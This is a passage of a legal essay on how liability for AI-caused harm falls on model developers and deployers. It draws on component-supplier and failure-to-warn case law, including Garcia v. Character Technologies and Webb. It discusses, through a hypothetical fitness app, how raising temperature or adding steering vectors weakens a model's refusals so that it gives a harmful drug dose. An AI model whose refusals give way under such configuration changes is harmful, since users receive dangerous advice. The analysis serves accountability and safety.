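A setting can work as intended and still have a legal side effect. Claude's text contains a hidden watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, on which the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. The EU's AI Act has rules on marking AI-generated text, and Anthropic tells deployers to work out for themselves what those rules require of their products. A fitness company that changed these settings on one of the listed models to make its replies livelier could lose the watermark, but Anthropic would have warned it. A similar warning about refusals would have given the company in the example a reason to test.

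### Adjustable filters above a fixed floor

Deployers using Google's Gemini API can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the safeguards. They can set each filter to block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, set it to also block content with a medium or low probability, or leave it off. Protections against what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children, are fixed.

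Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety", which means that it relies on the model to refuse. That is reasonable for a model running as Google tested it. The reason is weaker if a deployer changes something that makes refusals less reliable, and the filters don't turn on automatically when that happens. Google's newest models ignore the temperature setting, which removes the risk from changing it. A deployer who raises the temperature on an older model that accepts the setting ought to reconsider the filters at the same time.

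Turning a filter on might not have protected the user in the fitness case either. The filters score content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. A question about water pills before a weigh-in could get a low score even though a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. Only the strictest threshold blocks low-scoring content, and in a coaching app it would probably also block many harmless answers about diet and exercise. The deployer knows its users and is better placed than Google to make this trade-off.

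Both sides of a lawsuit could quote Google's advice. Google tells customers that the default behaviour covers most uses and that they should adjust the filters only if their application consistently requires it, so a deployer that left all of them off could say it had followed the advice. But elsewhere Google writes that "as the application owner, you are responsible" for knowing the harms an app may cause and for using the model safely. It recommends testing with questions that are innocent in themselves but lead to harmful answers, a description that fits the water-pill question. It also warns that a deployer will probably have to write its own test questions, because ready-made sets seldom fit the application.

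This is guidance, and Google says the law may impose other requirements. Still, a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful deployer does. A company that had received this advice would struggle to argue that it hadn't thought of testing. This argument would be weaker against the fitness company, whose model came from a developer that may have given no such advice.

Anthropic's Fable models run classifiers, filters that can stop a request or an answer. If a classifier declines a request to Fable 5.2, the deployer can have another model try it automatically, but Anthropic permits only Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 as the substitute. If the substitute then gave a harmful answer, the deployer would have chosen to retry and Anthropic would have approved the model.

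### Settings that need the developer's permission

Some developers check who a customer is before letting them run a model with weaker safeguards. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to get approval before turning a filter off. Anthropic sells essentially the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers and is open to all customers. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as having the same capabilities without those classifiers.

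To use the current version, Mythos 5.2, an organisation must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes, such as its Cyber Verification Program for security work. It can apply to the programme that covers its intended use or go through its contact at Anthropic. It must also accept 30 days of data retention, a condition that applies to Fable 5.2 as well. Retention could matter after an accident, because the user's question and the model's answer may still be available if somebody asks for them in time. Some safeguards may remain after approval, and Anthropic tells Mythos 5.2 customers to write software that can handle refusals.

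OpenAI also restricts access for security work. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company opened two tiers of its Daybreak service to approved defenders in August 2026, for use in "explicitly authorized engagements". In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which customers can use to reproduce security weaknesses in an authorised test environment.

When a deployer gets the developer's permission to weaken safeguards, both companies have fewer excuses. The deployer can hardly claim it didn't know about the change, because it asked for it. The developer has learned what the deployer plans to do. If it approved a fitness app's use of an unfiltered model, it could not easily claim that a question about water pills was unforeseeable.

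Developers can also restrict businesses they don't deal with directly. Since October 2026, a platform or reseller has been able to tell Anthropic which of its own customers each request is for. If Anthropic finds a safety violation, it can restrict that one customer instead of cutting off the whole platform. This gives the developer more control over these businesses and more knowledge of them, and a plaintiff could later use that knowledge against it.

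### Open weights

[Moonshot AI's own service shows where this control ends.]

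## Component suppliers and the claim against Google in Garcia v. Character Technologies

A developer that licenses a model to hundreds of businesses cannot keep track of what each one builds, especially when they run the weights on their own servers. Makers of components such as valves, tyres and car seats have long had the same problem, and American courts have a rule for them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied that rule to Google's alleged role in a chatbot app.

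### The rule and the reason for it

Section 5 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement protects a company that sells a component from claims about the finished product, with two exceptions. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury. It is also liable if it took part in integrating the component, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury. Courts require the supplier to have taken a substantial part in the integration. A valve that cracks below its rated pressure falls under the first exception. If a boiler maker fits a sound valve in the wrong place, the valve maker is liable only if it took a substantial part in that decision.

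The rule exists because a supplier can answer for its own component and warn buyers about it, but cannot reasonably keep track of every product that other companies make with it. The official commentary on § 5 applies the same reasoning to raw materials. If a seller of sand or kerosene were liable for how buyers used the material, it would have to become an expert in countless products and investigate manufacturers it doesn't control. Responsibility for a bad use therefore falls on the company that chose that use. In California, the rule protects suppliers from negligence claims as well as strict liability claims.

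The Supreme Court of California's *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012) shows how far this protection can extend. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, and the work released asbestos dust. Nearly 40 years later, he developed a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. His family sued Crane, which had made valves for the ship, and Warren, which had made pumps. Both had delivered these parts at least 20 years before he came aboard. By then, the Navy had replaced the original asbestos seals inside them. Other companies had made the replacement seals and the insulation around the outside.

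The court ruled for Crane and Warren. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. The two companies were not liable merely because they could have foreseen the use of asbestos or because their equipment was compatible with it. The Navy's specifications called for asbestos, and no evidence showed that the valves and pumps needed it to work. The family also argued that heat from the equipment had made the insulation crumble, but the court held that the heat was not a defect because valves and pumps in a steam system are bound to get hot.

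The court wrote in a footnote that the case against a manufacturer would be stronger if its product could not work without a defective part, or if the manufacturer had specified that part. It declined to say who should win such a case.

### Products that need a dangerous part

Seven years later, the US Supreme Court considered a version of that question in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, had developed cancer after working on ships fitted with pumps, blowers and turbines. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment as "bare metal", and the Navy had added the asbestos. The equipment needed asbestos to function as intended, unlike the equipment in *O'Neil*.

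Lower courts had used three different rules for such cases. Under the broadest, a manufacturer could be liable whenever it could foresee that someone would combine its product with a dangerous part. Under the narrowest, the bare-metal defence, it was not liable for a part it had neither supplied nor installed, even if its product was useless without one. By six votes to three, the Court chose a rule between these two. A manufacturer must warn users when:

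1. its product requires the addition of a part;
2. it has reason to know that the combination will probably be dangerous when people use it as intended; and
3. it has no reason to think that those people will recognise the danger.

A product can "require" a part if, for example, the manufacturer directs customers to add it or builds the product with a part that will wear out and need a similar replacement. The Court reasoned that the equipment maker often understands the final combination better than the part maker does, and that adding a warning is a small burden. It limited the ruling to maritime law, which has traditionally shown special concern for sailors, so state courts hearing ordinary injury claims can still follow *O'Neil*.

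Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent argued that the company that makes a dangerous product is best placed to warn about it, and has less incentive to do so if others share the duty. He also argued that someone who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about the blade but not about undercooked meat. Gorsuch thought the test was too vague to apply. It is unclear when a part is "required" rather than merely better than a costlier substitute, or whether a whole ship is one integrated product if a turbine and its insulation are. He suggested that money might explain the result, since the asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune, so the equipment makers may have been the only defendants left who could pay.

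If a court treated a setting as an added part, the developer in the fitness case would probably owe no warning under the *DeVries* test. A model that samples its answers needs some temperature, but not a high one, and it doesn't need a steering vector. The developer could owe a warning if its manual had told customers to raise the temperature for livelier conversation, because the Court counts a manufacturer's direction to add a part as a requirement.

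### What Google allegedly supplied

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned Character A.I., an app on which people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that Setzer had become addicted to the app within a couple of months and believed that its characters were real. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

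Character Technologies ran the app on its own model, so it was both developer and deployer. According to the complaint, its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had earlier worked at Google on LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation. In 2021, they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start the company. The complaint suggested that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023, Google also supplied cloud computing, including the specialised chips that the model ran on.

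Google asked the court to dismiss the claim. It argued that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app and no substantial participation in integrating one. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claim proceed.

Conway first considered whether Google had supplied a component. The app's use of technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public would not make Google a supplier. Conway compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make that company the label's supplier. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and Conway found that allegation sufficient.

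Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud infrastructure and chips. Conway found that this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The order contrasts this with a 2006 case in which a seat maker had designed its seats together with the car company Saturn. The court in that case found that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation, since most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

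Garcia also had to connect the integration to a defect and the defect to the death. The complaint alleged that the model's human-like manner made the app defective and led Setzer to read too much into what the characters wrote.

The reasoning about participation is the least convincing part of the order. Chips and servers let a model run but do not determine how it behaves inside an app. If supplying them were enough, the company that rented servers to the fitness app could be liable for a configuration it had never seen. Conway gave a better reason when discussing the separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. She noted that Google offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs, which would not be true of an ordinary server rental.

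Aiding and abetting also requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway found it plausible that Google had this knowledge, because its own employees had researched the dangers of its models. In a case about settings, a developer's internal tests could be similar evidence of knowledge if they showed that refusals failed at high temperatures. The plaintiff would still have to show that the developer knew what the deployer was doing.

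Open models are hard to classify as either published technology or a supplied component. A company that downloads weights runs the developer's actual model, which seems much closer to buying a component than to building a similar model from the ideas in a paper. *Garcia* does not settle whether giving weights away to anyone counts as supplying a component.

### Google's denial and the limits of the ruling

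Google denied helping to make or run the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Conway did not have to decide whether that was true, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss accepts the complaint's factual allegations and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Garcia made the allegation about the model's origins "on information and belief", meaning she believed it but could not vouch for it first-hand.

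It isn't entirely clear what component Google supplied. The order refers to Google's models, intellectual property and AI technology, and treats the cloud service mainly as evidence of participation. But according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman described the ruling as holding that Google could be liable for supplying "digital infrastructure". If Bergman's reading is right, hosting services are more exposed to liability than the order's wording suggests.

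The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling seemed to make any company that supplies a model for someone else's app strictly liable for the harm the app causes. Developers might then stop letting other businesses build on their models, which would leave the market to a few large companies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* likewise interpreted the decision as letting plaintiffs bring the entire AI supply chain into court.

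Both accounts overstate what Conway decided. Garcia had to allege that Google supplied something of its own, that it took a substantial part in the integration, and that the integration caused the defect. A developer that merely sold access to a sound model would have a strong argument that it took no substantial part in the integration. Goldman is more convincing in pointing out that later evidence could have changed the outcome. For example, Google might have shown that somebody had dealt with the early concerns about LaMDA before the app launched.

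### The settlement and what came after

Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle before a jury heard that evidence, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

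The settlement did not resolve whether Google had supplied a component. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, but a trial court's ruling on a complaint does not bind other judges.

Character.AI announced on October 12, 2026, that it had entered bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A family that had won a judgment against the app's maker alone might now be competing with its other creditors for payment. In the asbestos cases, plaintiffs likewise turned to companies that had made the pumps and valves as suppliers of asbestos went bankrupt. Small deployers are also likely to run out of money before their suppliers do, so plaintiffs will have reason to bring component claims against developers even where the deployer made the worse mistake.

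### Whether software is a product

The component rule belongs to product liability, so a court must first accept that an app or a model is a product. American courts disagree about this, and the answer often depends on what the plaintiff says went wrong. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, and on that basis have rejected claims that a video game or a film inspired somebody to kill.

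Apps are harder to classify, and in *Garcia* the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed conflicting decisions on whether they are products. In 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that it had distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff. The next year, a California state court found Facebook more like a service, though it did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm might be a product. A federal court in California instead compared the allegedly defective functions of social media platforms with tangible goods.

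Conway followed the functional approach, treating the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. Setzer's conversations were the immediate source of harm, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the decision as part of a trend of courts extending this design-based analysis from social media to standalone AI systems.

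Goldman thinks the distinction makes no sense, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app communicates. Google made a related argument in May 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that complaints about the chatbot's design were really complaints about its output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google both makes and offers Gemini, so that case is about what counts as a product, not about component suppliers.

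A claim about settings may survive this objection better than most. The user in the fitness case was hurt by words on a card, but the complaint could be about the temperature, the steering vector and the missing filter. Rerunning the question with and without the changed settings would let a court separate the design choice from the content of any single answer. That is harder to do with something as diffuse as a human-like manner.

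### A defective model or a sound one badly configured

If a court accepts that the model is a component, the injured user would argue that a model whose refusals fail at a permitted temperature is like a valve that leaks within its rated pressure. If the developer's software accepts temperatures up to 2.0 and its manual gives no warning about refusals, a deployer that chooses 1.5 is using the component within its stated limits. The reasonable alternative design would be a temperature cap or, since 2026, gated decoding.

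The user could also distinguish *O'Neil*, where the harmful dust came from asbestos that other companies had made. The developer's own weights produced the dose on the card, so it is hard to deny that the developer's product contributed substantially to the harm.

The developer would answer that the model refused the question at its default settings and that the deployer changed them. It could add that a high temperature setting is meant to make a model's choices less predictable, just as a steam valve is meant to carry steam and so gets hot. This comparison has limited force, because a developer can largely prevent a high temperature setting from weakening refusals, whereas nobody could have built a steam valve that stayed cool.

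On balance, a model looks like a defective component if it stops refusing many harmful requests at temperature settings its developer permits. A court would need evidence to decide how many failures are too many. Models fail to refuse some harmful requests even at ordinary temperatures, and a court is unlikely to call every model defective. The increase in failures between the default temperature and the highest permitted one may be a better guide than the number of failures at either setting.

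With open weights, the settings the developer permits are less clear, because the deployer's own software controls which temperatures are accepted. A temperature range that the developer recommends alongside the weights would be the closest equivalent to a component's pressure rating. If the developer recommends no range, the user would have to base the argument on what deployers ordinarily do.

The developer's position is stronger if the deployer builds a steering vector, because the developer could not have tested a vector that did not yet exist. The deployer then seems to have integrated a sound component badly, which makes the deployer responsible under § 5.

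The analogy is still imperfect. The *O'Neil* court relied partly on a New York decision that Goodyear had no duty to warn about exploding wheel rims that other companies made. Goodyear neither controlled the rims nor profited from them, and its tyres did not combine with them to create a new hazard. The first two reasons would protect the developer, which didn't make the vector and earned nothing from it. The third would not, because the danger arises only when someone adds the JSON vector to a model.

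Even a supplier of a sound component must warn buyers about the risks of the component itself. A warning that the model's refusals may weaken under steering concerns the model's own behaviour, so it could fall within the duty that Gorsuch and the *O'Neil* court accept. The developer could give this warning without knowing anything about fitness apps. A developer that knew of the effect and left it out of the manual would therefore have trouble using the deployer's choice of vector as a complete defence, though its liability might depend on how much the deployer already knew.

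### Recommended values and help with configuration

Developers often help customers use their models. They may publish recommended settings, and some send engineers to large customers. Whether this help amounts to substantial participation depends on how closely it relates to the customer's product and to the defect.

A developer that recommends a temperature in a public manual probably hasn't participated enough in the deployer's product to be liable for that participation. The seat maker in the case that Conway cited had worked directly with Saturn, which is much closer involvement than publishing one value for every deployer. But a recommendation can create liability in other ways. Both the *O'Neil* footnote and *DeVries* treat a manufacturer that specifies a dangerous part less favourably than one whose product merely works with it. A recommended value that disables refusals might also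 count as a defective instruction, which would be a fault in what the developer itself supplied.

If the developer's engineer built the JSON vector for the fitness company, the case for participation would be strong, because the engineer would have shaped how the model behaved in that app. That is more than Google allegedly did by providing chips. But the work must also have caused the defect. An engineer who helped the company cut its server costs would have participated in the project without affecting whether the app refused a question about water pills.

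It is harder to say whether a developer is liable for a change it only approves. When Microsoft lets a customer turn off a filter, it could have refused, but it doesn't design the customer's product. Under the car-seat decision, approval alone would probably not make it liable. But a developer that set conditions, such as requiring a replacement filter with a particular threshold, would be helping to decide how the app's safeguards work.

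This rule perversely lets a developer reduce its liability by refusing to help deployers, and small deployers need that help most. Refusing offers only limited protection, since the developer remains liable for a defective model or an inadequate warning. Good advice may also prevent the accident. Still, a cautious legal department could easily conclude that providing a short manual carries less legal risk than sending an engineer to help.

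### Whether a model stays separate from the app

A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model isn't a component in the usual sense. A valve does one job and doesn't change when it's installed, so an investigator can remove and examine it. The model in a chatbot app produces nearly everything the user reads, and its output depends on the system prompt, the settings and the conversation so far. Because the fitness app would be little more than a set of empty cards without its model, Gorsuch's question about where an integrated product ends is especially hard to answer here.

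The reason for protecting suppliers is also weaker when the developer hosts the model. Courts excuse a valve maker because it cannot monitor every boiler its valves are used in. A developer that runs its own API processes every request and can cut off a customer, so it has much more opportunity to notice and stop a dangerous configuration than Crane or Warren had.

However, liability under § 5 depends on whether the component was defective and who took part in the integration, not on whether the component can be physically separated from the product afterward. For settings, a test can often show whether the component was defective. If the model reliably refuses to answer the question once an expert has undone the deployer's changes, the cause lies in the configuration, and the remaining dispute is whether the developer should have made the model withstand those changes.

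A model's generality may even help its developer. In *O'Neil*, a lower court had limited the component defence to interchangeable or multi-use parts. The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision on other grounds and left open whether such a limit exists. A model that can power a fitness app, a legal search tool or a game would qualify even under the narrower version. The original reason for the rule also applies fully to open weights, since the developer can't see what happens after a download.

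*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law of component suppliers but does not assume that a model is the same as a physical part such as a valve. It proposes that courts consider each company's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

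These factors distinguish the fitness company's two changes better than the word "component" does. They favor holding the developer responsible for the temperature change, which the developer could test in advance, and the company responsible for the steering vector it built, at least if the developer had warned it about steering.

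## Relying on an informed buyer to pass on warnings: Webb v. Special Electric

A developer that warns the fitness company about steering has not warned the user who asks about water pills. In *Webb*, the 2016 asbestos case cited above for the component rule, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier may rely on an informed buyer to warn everyone else, but only if the supplier can prove that it had good reason to.

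### The broker, the pipe maker and the warehouse worker

During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. A South African mining company shipped the crocidolite directly to Johns-Manville's plants, and Special Electric took a commission without handling it. One of those plants, in Long Beach, made cement pipe. The pipe's formula didn't call for crocidolite, but the plant recycled broken pieces of other products into the mix, so traces of it ended up in the pipe.

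William Webb handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979 as a warehouseman and truck driver for a pipe supplier. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and he and his wife sued. The jury found Special Electric negligent and liable for failing to warn. It put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. The award against Special Electric was $900,000, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supported the company in the appeal.

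The trial judge overrode the verdict. Special Electric had argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville, and the evidence gave that argument some support. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was a health hazard. It had its own research department and didn't look to suppliers for advice on safe handling. The Webbs' own epidemiologist was not aware of any American company that knew more about asbestos. But an appeals court reversed the judge's decision, and the Supreme Court of California agreed that the verdict should stand.

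### What the supplier must prove

The rule that the court adopted is called the sophisticated intermediary defence. It starts from the supplier's duty to warn the people who will eventually encounter its material about any danger that it knows of or that available science could reveal. The supplier can meet that duty through its buyer if it proves that:

1. it gave the buyer adequate warnings, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger; and
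2. it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people downstream.

A supplier "actually" relied on the buyer only if it was counting on the buyer at the time to pass on warnings. A jury can infer this from how the two companies dealt with each other. *The sophisticated intermediary defense in products liability* (Mittal, 2017) suggests looking for a contract that required the buyer to pass warnings on, an assurance that it would, or evidence that the supplier asked how the buyer warned its customers. If the finished product had never carried a warning, the supplier would struggle to explain why it expected one.

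Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on the gravity of the risk, the likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on, and the feasibility of warning users directly. The court took these factors from the American Law Institute's restatements, chiefly comment n to section 388 of the 1965 version. Metzger's *Does the Sophisticated Intermediary Defense Apply in Toxic Tort Cases?* quotes the comment at length. Under it, suppliers are expected to take more care as the danger increases. A supplier of something only slightly dangerous can usually assume that its buyer will pass a warning on, unless it knows the buyer is careless. If the product is highly dangerous, the supplier may have to find out what sort of company the buyer is. If the danger is very great, trusting even a buyer with a good record may be unreasonable.

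A supplier's reliance on a buyer to pass on warnings is more reasonable if the buyer knows the risks, has a reputation for care or has its own legal duty to warn. It is less reasonable if the buyer has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a manufacturer may lose sales by telling customers what is in its product. The feasibility of warning users directly usually favours bulk suppliers, because they can't put a lasting label on material that is delivered by the tankload and made into another product.

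### Why the defence failed

Special Electric barely presented the defence. It never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and it didn't ask for a jury instruction on the point. The court considered the defence anyway and found the evidence too weak on both parts of it.

Johns-Manville plainly knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. Experts at trial estimated the risk at five to several hundred times that of chrysotile, the common form that Johns-Manville mined in Quebec. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was the safer fibre. Johns-Manville required its suppliers' bags to carry a warning that breathing asbestos dust could cause serious harm, although a plant supervisor recalled that the crocidolite bags had no such label until the early 1980s. The label would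 have given the same warning for crocidolite as for any other asbestos, and the court did not decide whether that would have been adequate.

The record also contained no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn people who handled the pipe. A former employee testified that before the mid-1970s Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers, so the jury could have found any such reliance unjustified.

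The ruling is narrow. The trial judge had overridden a jury, so the court read the evidence in the Webbs' favour and asked only whether it could support the verdict. A supplier with better proof of what its buyer knew might persuade another jury. Special Electric lost the defence but bore less than a fifth of the fault.

### The objection to "should have been aware"

Appellate Strategist's *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (2016) reports that the court adopted the defence unanimously but split 5–2 on how to apply it. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Ming Chin, agreed that Special Electric should lose but objected to excusing a supplier's failure to warn on the ground that its buyer *should* have known the danger. A supplier can warn its direct buyer with a few lines in the contract or on the packaging. Cantil-Sakauye would therefore have required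 a supplier either to give that warning or to know that the buyer actually knew the danger. Otherwise, each company in a supply chain could assume that the next one knew, and none would give a warning.

The majority drew the "should have known" standard mainly from the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Johnson, an air-conditioning technician, said he developed lung disease because he had heated pipes containing leftover refrigerant, which can break down into toxic phosgene gas. He sued an equipment maker for not warning him. But he held the highest federal certification for the work, and his trade had known about the danger since at least 1931. Johnson said he had read the refrigerant's safety sheet without understanding that he should avoid heating the refrigerant. The court ruled against him, reasoning that a manufacturer cannot check what each technician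 has learned or forgotten, and that warning people about what their trade already knows teaches them to ignore warnings.

*Johnson* established the sophisticated user defence, which applies when the injured person is the expert. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), requires the defendant to prove that the plaintiff's own position, training or experience should have revealed the risk. Unlike Johnson, Webb had no such training. The user of a fitness app doesn't have it either, so a developer sued by that user would need the intermediary defence.

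Cantil-Sakauye argued that *Johnson* was a poor basis for the majority's rule, since a manufacturer can't question every technician but can easily tell one buyer what it knows. Chin had written the *Johnson* opinion, which gives the argument extra weight. The argument also applies well to language models. A developer that already publishes a page explaining what each setting does could add a sentence about refusals with almost no effort, and there seems to be little reason for the law to excuse it for not doing so.

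### "Test your deployment" or a number

If the developer's manual had said only "test your deployment for safety before launch", the fitness company might have tried some coaching questions, seen good answers and believed it had complied.

A specific notice would name the setting, the effect and the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the developer could state what share of refused prompts the model sometimes answers at temperatures of 1.0 and 2.0. That share rose about fivefold in tests by Howard and colleagues. An average across models would have the same fault as the asbestos label, because models differ widely. The notice should also give the test conditions, including the method of shortening the candidate list, since a deployer using another method might see different losses.

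The developer can't publish a rate for a steering vector that a customer hasn't built yet. It can still warn the deployer that even a formatting vector may weaken refusals, a risk the fitness company didn't know about, and tell the deployer to test for it.

Courts outside California have also distinguished knowing about a hazard in general from knowing the particular way it can hurt someone. In *Natural Gas Odorizing v. Downs*, a 1997 Indiana case that Metzger describes, the court held that a gas utility knows gas is dangerous but doesn't necessarily know about odour fade, in which gas loses the added smell that alerts people to a leak. A model's refusals are closely comparable, since they too are a safeguard that can weaken without the buyer noticing. In a Florida case recounted in the Florida Supreme Court's *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Union Carbide had given the manufacturer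 Georgia-Pacific "limited information" about the asbestos in its joint compound, and none of it reached a carpenter who sanded the compound. An appeals court upheld a verdict of $1,153,000 that put all the fault on Union Carbide.

The developer's best precedent is probably *Fierro*, a 1982 California decision discussed in *Johnson*. A company had bought a bare truck chassis and fitted a refrigeration unit to it. The court remarked that such a buyer "does not have to be told that gasoline is volatile" or that sparks can ignite it. A developer could similarly argue that every deployer knows models sometimes answer harmful requests. But the truck's fuel tank was in plain view, and nothing about the chassis was known only to its maker. Weakened refusals are much harder to notice, and a developer that has measured them knows something its customers do not, so a general notice from that developer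 would probably fail the first part of the *Webb* test.

This gives developers a reason not to measure risks. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks, and a developer that has never tested refusals at high temperatures has no bad results it could be faulted for omitting from its manual. California's standard reduces that incentive because the duty to warn covers knowable dangers as well as known ones. Researchers have published a method for measuring the effect of temperature, so a developer would have trouble arguing that this effect was unknowable. It could more easily defend the effect of an unusual vector as unforeseen.

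The user must also show that a better notice would have made a difference. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* predicts that defendants in AI cases will dispute whether a proposed warning would have changed anyone's behaviour. If the fitness company had ignored a general instruction to test, the developer would argue that the company would also have ignored a table of refusal rates. That seems doubtful, because a measured fivefold rise gives a small company a reason to test, which a routine instruction does not.

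### When a deployer counts as sophisticated

Without an adequate warning, the developer would have to show that it knew the deployer was, or should have been, aware of the specific danger. Johns-Manville had a whole research department, but according to Cantil-Sakauye, the research described at trial concerned product development and did not show that the company had studied crocidolite's effects on people. Similarly, the fitness company had an engineer skilled enough to build a steering vector, but skill at making a model produce tidy cards is weak evidence that someone understands how the change affects refusals.

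It is also difficult to say what deployers as a group should know. The technicians in *Johnson* had to pass a federal exam that covered the danger, but a company can put a language model in an app without any licence. The test in *Johnson* is what a trade knew at the date of the injury, not when the manufacturer made the product, so a developer that never gave a warning might later be excused if the effect of steering on refusals became common knowledge among engineers. A few research papers from 2026 are unlikely to make it common knowledge, at least for a company that makes fitness apps.

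The case is different if the customer is another AI laboratory or a firm whose business is testing models. A developer could also find out what a customer knows by requiring customers who apply for weaker safeguards to submit their own refusal tests. The developer would then have direct evidence of the customer's knowledge, enough to satisfy even Cantil-Sakauye's stricter rule.

### Relying on the deployer to act

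*Webb* describes a buyer that passes warnings on. But the fitness app's user wants to know how many pills to take, and could do nothing with a warning about the model's temperature or the sampling settings listed on the card.

A California appeals court had faced the same difficulty with ski bindings. In 1981, Cathy Persons rented skis from a shop and wore her own boots, which were made of a soft plastic that grips the binding unless someone lubricates it. She fell, the bindings didn't release, and she injured her knee. As Justice Scotland explained in *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc* (1990), the distributor, Salomon, had no practical way to warn her. Even her own expert said he would have trouble picking out such boots in a store and would use a special measuring device to be sure. Salomon had instead taught rental shops, through manuals and certification courses, to recognise the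 boots and treat them. The court held that Salomon could rely on the shop to warn the skier and to prevent the harm by lubricating the boots or refusing to rent. It compared renters to passengers in a small plane, who depend on the pilot to judge a safe load.

Model settings are more like Salomon's bindings than like asbestos. The bindings were safe with ordinary boots, and the danger came from a combination that only the shop could see and correct. For a model, then, reliance would mean counting on the deployer to test refusals and, if they had weakened, to lower the temperature, repair the vector or add a filter. *Webb* cites *Persons* with approval, so a developer has good authority for this reading. But the developer would need to tell deployers how to detect and fix the problem, as Salomon had told the shops.

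To prove that it actually relied on the deployer, a developer could point to a contract term requiring refusal tests after every change of settings. A request to see the results would be stronger evidence. A developer that posts weights for anonymous download has no dealings with its deployers from which a jury could infer reliance. It can put a testing clause in the licence, but comment n warns against entrusting a highly dangerous article to someone the supplier knows nothing about. A model's danger depends on its use, and a wrong drug dose is serious even if an app rarely gives one.

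Under *Webb*, a supplier cannot ignore known facts that point to a substantial risk that its buyer will fail to warn. If a developer hosts the model and its own records show a coaching app running at a temperature of 1.8 and giving out drug doses, the developer can no longer reasonably assume that the deployer is taking care of safety. The deployer's incentives also matter, and the fitness company behind the app had a commercial reason to leave the temperature high.

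Direct warnings are also more feasible than they were for asbestos. Special Electric couldn't print anything on Johns-Manville's pipe, but a developer's model generates the text on the card, and the developer could train it to add a caution whenever it mentions a dose. However, this behavior would come from training, as refusals do, so settings that weaken refusals might weaken it too.

### Claims about the design

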